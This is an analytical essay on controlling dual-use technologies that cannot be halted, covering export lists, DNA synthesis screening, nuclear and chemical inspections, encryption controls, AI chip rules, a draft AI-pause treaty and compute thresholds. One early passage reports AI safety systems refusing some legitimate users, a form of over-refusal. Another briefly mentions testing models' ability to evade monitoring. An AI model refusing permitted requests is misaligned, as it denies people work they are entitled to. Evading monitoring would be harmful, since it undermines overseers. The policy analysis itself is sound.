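# Control strategies for dual-use technologies when production and use cannot be stopped

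## What dual-use means, and why some technologies can be halted and others cannot

A dual-use technology can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and many laboratory methods used to make vaccines could also be used in a weapons programme. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone gives governments little guidance. For a handful of weapons, governments have agreed to give up the harmful application and found ways to check that others did the same. Artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology are harder to control because hospitals, firms and universities already depend on both, the harmful uses often look like the legitimate ones, and few governments would want to stop either. That leaves governments with partial controls on scarce inputs, forbidden purposes, orders, users and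 medical treatment.

### Items, users and contexts

Export-control law usually starts with the item being exported. The European Union's 2021 export regulation defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An annex lists the items that need a licence before they leave the EU, from nuclear materials to lasers and computers. Control also depends partly on who is buying and why, because the regulation covers unlisted goods if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

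Biosecurity specialists have mostly defined dual use by the user and the context. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, ed., 2016), a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a 2004 definition from the US National Academy of Sciences, under which the dilemma arises when the same technologies can be used for human betterment or bioterrorism. A University of Maryland group extended the idea to well-meant research that causes harm by accident. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, describe a similar shift in the term's meaning. They say a US congressional office coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful uses. Arms-control officials now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses, while wider debates contrast a good primary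 purpose with a harmful secondary one.

These contrasts classify some cases differently. An army's reconnaissance drone is military but may be lawful, while a poisoner's toxin is harmful but not military. The contrast between legitimate and harmful fits AI and biotechnology better, because many of the people who might misuse them do not belong to an army.

Defining dual use by context requires somebody to know the context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how the same question to an AI model can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, while the model's safety system has no information about either. The system therefore refuses some legitimate users and answers some dangerous ones. Wybitul proposes checking users' identities and reserving sensitive answers for those who pass. Misuse also does not always involve a device that an inspector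 could find. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, gives the example of vulnerability assessment, which means one thing when aid workers apply it to disaster victims and another when border guards apply it to migrants or soldiers apply it to targets. A list of controlled equipment would not capture the method's movement between these settings.

### Breadth, convergence and effects on people

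A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of an economy. Economists' standard examples are the steam engine and the digital computer. This breadth is separate from dual use. Uranium enrichment is clearly dual-use but has only two or three applications, while AI is both dual-use and general-purpose. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for the scale of its worst outcomes and with the Industrial Revolution for its reach. He thinks AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in how fast it spreads. Fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas an AI model spreads easily once its developer publishes the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter it.

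Convergence here means combining AI and biotechnology, so that software designs what laboratories make. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* divides the combination into three layers: models that predict and design, biological data that make the predictions useful, and manufacturing that turns the result into a substance. Each layer is useful by itself, but turning a digital design into a physical substance takes all three. Teran (2026), introducing a survey of the field, reports that protein-design tools have become faster and easier to use, and that software agents that write and run code have opened computational biology to many more researchers. She judges that progress is outpacing governance.

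Both technologies also act directly on people in ordinary use, not only in accidents or attacks. Drugs, gene therapies and pathogens act through the body. In October 2026 the company Radical Numerics announced that doctors had given a patient bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) that its genome model had designed. TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) notes that the company has published nothing about the outcome. Chatbots and synthetic video act through belief and behaviour. OpenAI's risk framework now lists harmful manipulation beside biological and cyber risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Other software affects people through decisions about them, as when a doctor acts on its reading of a scan or on the dose it matched to a patient's genome.

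The law treats these routes very differently. A company needs a regulator's permission before it gives people a new drug, but it generally does not need permission to release a new chatbot to millions of Americans, because Congress has enacted no law that gives an agency broad authority over AI.

### One protein, from idea to patient

A harmless example shows where the controls apply. Suppose a team uses AI to design a new antibody, a protein that binds to a target on a tumour.

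The team begins with knowledge from published papers and public databases of proteins and disease targets. Controls at this step are limited and largely voluntary. Funders attach conditions, university committees review projects, and journal editors sometimes ask for cuts. The concern is uplift, meaning how much better a person performs with a tool than without it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites the latest International AI Safety Report's finding that general-purpose AI can supply detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including laboratory instructions. The survey recommends proportionate limits on publishing exceptionally dangerous procedures, but warns that too much secrecy would obstruct public-health preparation. None of these controls or proposed limits would affect work on a tumour antibody.

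The next step is design, using a biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. *Citrini Therapeutics*, by the investment writer Citrini (2026), describes how short this step can be. In August 2026 his team, working at Anthropic's offices, gave one of the company's internal models an idea for a set of proteins. Overnight the model ran more than 300 sub-agents on more than 300 processors and sent the finished designs to a laboratory for synthesis and testing. This is a single run, reported by an enthusiast who had the developer's help and hardware, so it gives little idea of what an unsupported amateur could do. The controls available at this step are testing a model before release, logging its use, and managed access, which means giving a tool or dataset only to vetted users, or in tiers according to vetting. Publishing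 a model's weights removes most of these controls. US policy leaves design largely unrestricted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House research policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational work, even on software that could design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or other entity of concern.

To make the protein, a team needs DNA that encodes it and cells that will produce it, and most teams buy the DNA. That purchase is a chokepoint, a step that nearly every user must go through and that few suppliers control. Suppliers can apply synthesis screening at this step, checking the order and the customer before they make anything. Since 5 November 2026, White House policy has required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers that screen. The requirement also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines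 that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. Many designs also fail during production. TechRadar reports that when researchers synthesised 285 bacteriophage genomes written by an earlier AI model, 16 produced viable viruses.

Access rules determine who may hold the finished material. Antibodies are bought and sold through ordinary commerce. The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it is the only part of American biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. Export licensing governs the movement of these pathogens and toxins across borders. The select agent rules are list-based, meaning they name the items they control. The July 2026 policy is closer to a function-based rule because it covers any agent that research would give defined dangerous properties.

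The controls in this sequence are strictest when a drug is used on people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear a drug before the first person is dosed, and it bases that decision on evidence about the molecule, regardless of how the company found it. Biolojic Design (2026), which creates antibodies with AI, announced on 12 November that the FDA had cleared it to begin the first human trial of a cancer antibody. The company's earlier AI-designed antibody is in phase 2, when doctors look for signs that a drug works. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026.

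In the legitimate case, the aftermath consists of side-effect reports, product withdrawals and lawsuits. After a deliberate release, it would consist of detection and treatment. The Belfer Center considers American public-health systems too reactive in these areas because they often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread.

Control therefore tightens as the protein becomes a physical product and gets closer to use in patients. This is more reassuring for medicine than for security. Someone who means to cause harm has no reason to apply for a clinical trial, so the strongest control applies only to people who intend to comply. Protection against deliberate misuse depends mainly on controls over design, production and access, and then on how well society has prepared to respond if they fail.

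### When states can agree to stop

Halting a technology, or even one military use of it, normally requires an agreement between states that distrust each other. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the most systematic account of when such agreements succeed. Vaynman and Volpe note that nearly all military technology has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements work and others fail. They attribute most of the difference to two properties that vary from one technology to the next.

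Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's harmful uses from its legitimate ones, or in this theory its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look alike, whether they follow the same path of development, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a culture of bacteria looks the same in a vaccine plant and a weapons plant. When distinguishability is low, a state needs close inspection to detect cheating.

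Integration is how widely a technology is used across civilian and military life. The more integrated a technology is, the more unrelated secrets an inspection exposes. An inspector checking that a factory makes no armed drones also learns about the unarmed military drones, power systems and commercial designs on the same floor. Nuclear plants mostly stand apart from other industry, so an inspector there learns little about anything else. An agreement has to reveal enough to detect cheating without exposing too many other secrets, and the two properties together determine whether this is possible.

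| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Few obstacles. Long-range rockets since 1970 | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate intrusive inspection. Nuclear technology |
| **Wide use** | Inspection gives away secrets, but states can watch from a distance or limit visits. Warships, aircraft, artillery | The "dead zone": states need inspection and cannot afford it. Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 |

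To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and split them into 29 episodes because some, such as rockets, changed character over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to freeze ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space launchers and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets refused inspections that could have let the Americans tell them apart. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and space launchers had become visibly different. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and limits on missiles followed.

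Weapons in space became harder to control as spacecraft became more capable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear and other strategic weapons out of orbit, with no inspections, because early satellites were simple enough to identify from afar. In the 1970s spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round the Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a method they would accept for proving it harmless.

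On this account, biology entered the dead zone with the molecular revolution of 1953. States agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, but without any means of verifying it. The authors argue that AI belongs there too, because military and civilian systems will differ mainly in code that no state will let a rival inspect. For such technologies, they recommend rules on behaviour instead of limits on capability.

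Of the 29 episodes, 23 are rated as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral, and none as evidence against it. This is a good result, but the same team proposed the theory and assigned the ratings, and two of the ratings are questionable. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement ever emerged. The data set records failed efforts to reach agreements on satellites, drones and cyber weapons, but none on motor vehicles. If nobody sought a treaty, its absence is weak evidence that one was impossible. The more serious problem is that chemical technology and modern biology receive identical scores (low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration), yet chemistry is classed among the technologies that states can inspect and biology falls in the dead zone. The two dimensions as scored do not explain why the Chemical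 Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system while its biological counterpart has none.

### Nuclear, biological and information technology

Harris reached a compatible ranking in 2016 by a different method, comparing the measures in force for each technology. She ranked nuclear technology as the most governable, biology second, and information technology (chiefly cyber weapons) as the least. Nuclear technology began as a government weapons project, and governments have remained central to it. Fifteen countries had enrichment or reprocessing plants, and fewer than ten supplied the equipment. Biology began in civilian laboratories, and the Australia Group, an association of states that coordinate export controls, already listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins. Cyber weapons need no special materials, and Harris cited an estimate of fifteen billion devices connected to the internet.

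She also concluded that governments restrict themselves only when the stakes are high enough, and that in past cases those stakes had been human lives. Cyberattacks had stolen data and wrecked machinery but, as far as she could tell, had killed nobody, and governments kept using them.

Ten years later, nuclear technology has moved least along the line. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) rates the risk that AI will widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons below the chemical and biological risk, because the materials remain so hard to get. Biology now sits at more than one point. Its design stage has become software and shares most of the features that made information technology hard to govern, while its production stage still depends on suppliers and laboratories that a government can find. Regulation has followed the same split. The guidelines for screening gene orders that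 Harris cited have given way to a condition on federal money, though the Belfer Center still counts the lack of binding rules for all private suppliers as a major gap.

Information technology has changed in a way that weakens the case for Harris's ranking. Harris found no special materials or facilities for regulators to monitor, and that is still true of most malicious software. But Makrehchi observes that AI, like earlier waves of computing, spreads fast among users while its production stays concentrated. Concentrated production gives regulators something to monitor. The stakes also look higher. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy framework that Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026 lists offensive cyber operations alongside biological weapons as catastrophic risks. If Harris was right that stakes drive restraint, this shift in perception could matter more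 than any technical change, although a company's proposal is not a government decision.

### Is "cannot be stopped" a technical fact?

A critic could accept most of this and still object that calling a technology unstoppable presents a political judgement as a property of the machine. There is good evidence for this charge, known as technological determinism. In his chapter on cyber weapons in Harris's volume, Herbert Lin gives four reasons why so few controls exist, and one of them, that the weapons are "too useful for governments to give up", is about what governments want. Harris reports that American biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies opposed on-site inspections during the failed attempt to add a compliance protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and that countries which export reactors resisted tighter conditions on their sales. The unexplained gap between the chemical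 and biological treaties also supports the critic's case. Finally, those who profit from a technology have an interest in the claim that nobody can restrain it.

Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology has a separate effect on whether states can agree to limits, other things being equal. Their best evidence is a comparison in which other things were nearly equal. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic missiles. In the same months they were failing to agree on anti-satellite weapons, and those talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations that December. Political will was evidently enough for a treaty on missiles but not for one on anti-satellite weapons. The number of producers also matters. A bargain can hold among fewer than ten supplier states, but when thousands of firms and laboratories supply a technology,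 those that stop lose out while the rest carry on.

A narrower claim survives the objection. At present, no government could verify that its rivals had stopped developing AI or biotechnology without giving up more secrecy and more benefits than it would accept. What verification requires can change, as it did for rockets once missiles went into silos, and a government frightened enough might accept sacrifices that it refuses today. The claim also does not cover single activities, some of which states have banned while leaving the surrounding technology alone. Makrehchi's reassurance that past upheavals became governable through new norms and institutions is weaker support than it sounds, because several of his examples, including the printing press and the internet, are technologies that societies adapted to and never halted.

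Vaynman and Volpe recommend behaviour rules, but acknowledge that these let states respond only after the damage is done. They think the risk may be tolerable, and for a disabled satellite it may be. The approach is much less suited to a pathogen that spreads from person to person, which is a reason to look for control earlier in the chain, at the inputs, orders and tools.

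## Counting scarce materials: nuclear safeguards, chemical inspections and AI chips

Some dangerous technologies need materials that are scarce enough for inspectors to count. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties both depend on this. Governments agreed to declare certain materials and to let inspectors check the declarations. Neither treaty halted civilian production, and more than 400 power reactors and several thousand declared chemical sites operate under them today. People who want to pause AI development often point to this record, because the most capable AI models also depend on a scarce physical input, specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

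### The nuclear bargain and its arithmetic

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on all their civilian nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to build reactors and trade in nuclear technology for civilian use. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties.

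The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material through the accounts and inspections known as nuclear safeguards. The central term in its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

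At a power station the accounts are simple, because fuel arrives and leaves in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that dissolve the fuel or grind it to powder have to measure it instead. There, inspectors draw up a material balance for each period, much as a shop does at stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

The recorded and measured amounts of material never match exactly, because some material sticks to pipes, some leaves in the waste, and every scale and chemical analysis has an error. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the gap is larger than these losses and errors can explain.

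Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. That 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if the operator is honest, several bombs' worth of plutonium could be unaccounted for at the end of the year.

Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation of the measurement error. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss can rely on the balance only for losses of at least about 3.3 standard deviations, which is roughly 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

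Balancing the plant's material accounts every month makes a single large theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so the measurement error shrinks to 6.7 kg and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect falls to about 22 kg. Monthly accounts help much less against a slow theft, because an instrument that always reads 1% high repeats its error every month, and over a year the errors add up to the same 80 kg. Inspectors at large plants therefore also seal containers, run cameras and, at the biggest sites, keep people there whenever the plant is operating.

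Real plants have had gaps of this size. At the THORP reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell. Staff found the leak in April 2005, months after it began, when they investigated a discrepancy in the accounts. The older weapons programmes kept less accurate accounts. According to a 2014 report from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, nearly six tons of material was unaccounted for in the American weapons programme alone, enough for at least 800 crude bombs. Much of that is probably measurement error, residue and waste, but nobody can show that all of it is.

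### Chemical weapons: three lists and a spot check

Industry uses toxic chemicals in far larger quantities than plutonium, and no inspectorate could account for all of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how much civilian use they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives declarations and sends inspectors.

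| | What it contains | When a site must declare | Which sites inspectors visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Warfare agents and close precursors with almost no civilian use, such as sarin | Nearly all production. A state may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine and protection | Declared production sites, regularly |
| **Schedule 2** | Toxic chemicals and precursors with modest commercial uses | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Those above ten times the declaration threshold |
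| **Schedule 3** | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | A selection of those above 200 tonnes a year |

Owners must also declare factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some could switch to making weapons. Inspectors at an industrial site check that the plant makes what its owner declared and look for any sign of Schedule 1 agents. The treaty requires them to protect the company's trade secrets. A government that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, but no government did so in the treaty's first quarter-century.

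The thresholds work because armies needed chemical weapons by the tonne, and a factory that makes tonnes of a chemical has deliveries, waste and staff. A culture of bacteria can grow from a single vial, so no weight limit would separate a harmless amount from a dangerous one. This is one plausible reason why chemistry has an inspectorate and biology does not, a difference that Vaynman and Volpe's scores for distinguishability and integration do not explain.

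### How cheating came to light

Among recorded safeguards violations, North Korea's is the clearest success for measurement. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and found that it had done so more than once. When the agency asked to see two waste stores, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so detecting the violation did not stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

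Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material during the 1980s and reported nothing amiss, while Iraq worked on enrichment in buildings it had not declared. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. An Iranian opposition group exposed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors then found that Iran had failed to report earlier imports and experiments. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship bringing it centrifuge parts.

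Three of the four cases therefore came to light through war, intelligence or informers. Safeguards appear to have worked better at inspected plants, since no public evidence shows that any of the four states secretly took a bomb's worth of material from one. Iraq, Iran and Libya tried to build separate facilities, which cost more, took longer and gave outsiders more to find. In response to the Iraq case, the IAEA offered states an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples in places where no nuclear material has been declared. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran has not.

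Violations of the chemical weapons treaty have mostly come to light after someone used the weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. A sarin attack in 2017 showed that the declaration had been incomplete or that production had resumed, and in 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights. British scientists identified a Novichok nerve agent after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018. Novichok agents were not on any of the treaty's schedules, although its general ban on toxic chemicals for hostile purposes already covered them. Member states added them to Schedule 1 in 2019.

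### Export lists, and why they failed for encryption

Export controls back up the treaties by restricting what suppliers may sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing to sell listed equipment only to buyers that accepted safeguards. Lists like this delay weapons programmes more than they prevent them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of firms in several countries, though Libya never got a working enrichment plant.

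The United States tried the same method on encryption and failed. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to export anything but weak versions. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon circulated abroad. The customs service investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover.

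The controls also hurt the companies that obeyed them. Netscape had to ship a weakened version of its web browser to foreign customers, and in 1995 a French researcher decrypted a message from it in eight days with ordinary computers. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, so the rules mostly kept American firms out of a market that others already supplied. The White House relaxed them in January 2000. The weak versions stayed in use, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force some modern websites to fall back on them.

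Centrifuges need precise parts from a limited number of workshops, whereas encryption software can be copied for free. The mathematics behind it was already public, and online shops needed strong encryption as much as foreign armies did. Inspections could not have controlled it because there was no physical stock to count.

The weights of a trained AI model are a file, like PGP, while the chips used to train it have to be manufactured and shipped. US policy tried to control both. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but it kept and extended the controls on chips.

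### Chips as the countable input

The computing used to train a model is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations performed. Frontier models need thousands of expensive chips working together. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. This is a narrower chokepoint than the nuclear supply chain ever had, and it is the best argument that governments could stop AI if they wanted to.

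Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, have turned the argument into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would:

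- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor those above 10²²
- ban any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities
- find the chips that already exist, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory
- restrict research that would make AI models more capable or make cheating easier to hide.

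The limits on chips and on training runs support each other. Sixteen H100 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would take them two years at full use. Anyone trying to break the ban faster would need more chips, which the coalition would be watching for.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are whole objects, while some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. But counting chips doesn't show how they are used. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, which makes AI computing hard to distinguish in Vaynman and Volpe's sense. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the machines. Past use may also be harder to detect, because a finished training run may leave only a file, whereas a hidden enrichment plant leaves traces that a swab can pick up years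 later.

The nuclear precedent only partly supports the proposal. The NPT's preamble, which Scher and colleagues take as a model for their own, promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology to every party, and the draft treaty would similarly leave existing AI models in use. However, the NPT sets no ceiling on civilian output, while the draft would forbid large training runs for any purpose. The nearest precedent in the chemical treaty is the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 agents, which hardly any industry wanted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they would work. They also note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and argue that even one such exception would be too many for superintelligence.

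Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies less on a ban. The United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and either power could eventually halt the chips remotely. Critics had called this a global surveillance state, but the blog replies that American law already treats makers and sellers of addictive medicines in much the same way, with little burden. The comparison is fair for the burden on companies, but it does not cover the remote switch, which has no equivalent in the regulation of medicines. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the politics of the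 plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside self-interest.

### The US chip rule of November 2026

Governments have so far counted chips for a narrower reason, to keep them from rivals. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Firms based in China could no longer buy the best chips, but apparently they could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

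A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a listed group of countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre later starts serving a restricted company, it needs a licence even for chips already installed. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips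 bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report monthly.

The licence threshold of 12 million units equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 units each. The table gives the training time at full speed for a cluster of that size and for the 16-chip cluster from the draft treaty. Actual times would be longer because real clusters run well below full speed.

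| Training run | 16 H100s (draft treaty's limit) | About 758 H100s (US licence threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 7 days | 4 hours |
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 years | 15 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 20 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁶ operations | 200 years | 4 years |

A restricted company could therefore train a model using 10²⁵ operations without reaching the licence threshold. The rule would obstruct the largest training runs but would not amount to a pause, and BIS did not present it as one.

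Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also lobbied for a new statute, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to restrict such sales. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited them. Policy on direct chip sales, however, has loosened. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, officials stopped presuming that they would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began judging each application separately.

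The effect of four years of export controls is hard to judge. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about six months. Skeptics can cite this small gap as evidence that computing power matters less than policymakers assume. 80,000 Hours concludes instead that China keeps up only with American help and would fall behind without it.

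### When the dangerous quantity keeps shrinking

The deeper difficulty with counting chips is that developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer operations. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg because of nuclear physics, and it will still be about 8 kg in fifty years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, it would drop from 8 kg to less than 1 kg in two years, and the measurement error at the hypothetical plant would equal 90 bombs' worth of plutonium instead of ten.

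The same trend would weaken the 16-chip limit. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about a ninth as many after two years, which the small cluster could finish in under three months. After four years, the cluster would need nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

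Figures from Anthropic suggest that more efficient training already keeps some frontier models below the thresholds in use. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with its own figures, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that he credited rapid progress in algorithms.

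Regulators had built rules around that number, including the withdrawn export rule on model weights, which started at 10²⁶. ITHome's Chinese report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* relays comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic had accepted the figure as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish added that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stop growing. Competitors might have reasons to doubt a company that advertises its own efficiency, but the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

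Measures other than operation counts have problems too. Kaplan accepts that loss is a useful research tool, but it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks also carries risks. He proposes combining several measures, including tests of finished models' capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, with outside evaluators who can see inside the company.

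METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates both such access and its limits. Anthropic invited in METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. A Chinese inspector would be less welcome, and this is the integration problem that keeps AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

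### The reply from those who favour a pause

Supporters of a pause anticipated most of this. Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as chips because they expect algorithms to improve. They argue that so few people can do this research, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, that governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Monitored training runs could be limited to approved methods, so that an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower a threshold for thirty days without waiting for the governing council to vote. These measures answer the technical objection, but monitoring thousands of scientists is much more intrusive than tracking machines.

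Supporters also dispute how much the December figures prove. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called them bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Plan A in particular makes algorithms public on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them dangerously will be monitored. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described "most" of its models, and that its strongest, the Fable series, may have needed more computation. He guessed that a first version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods need a third as many, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. By the same reasoning, another threefold saving would lower the figure again.

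A stronger reply is to audit all of a company's computing instead of its individual training runs, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the records. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing for research that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers. Regulators could then cap the research share. Better algorithms come largely from experiments that need chips, so such a cap would slow the algorithmic progress that undermines a limit on single runs.

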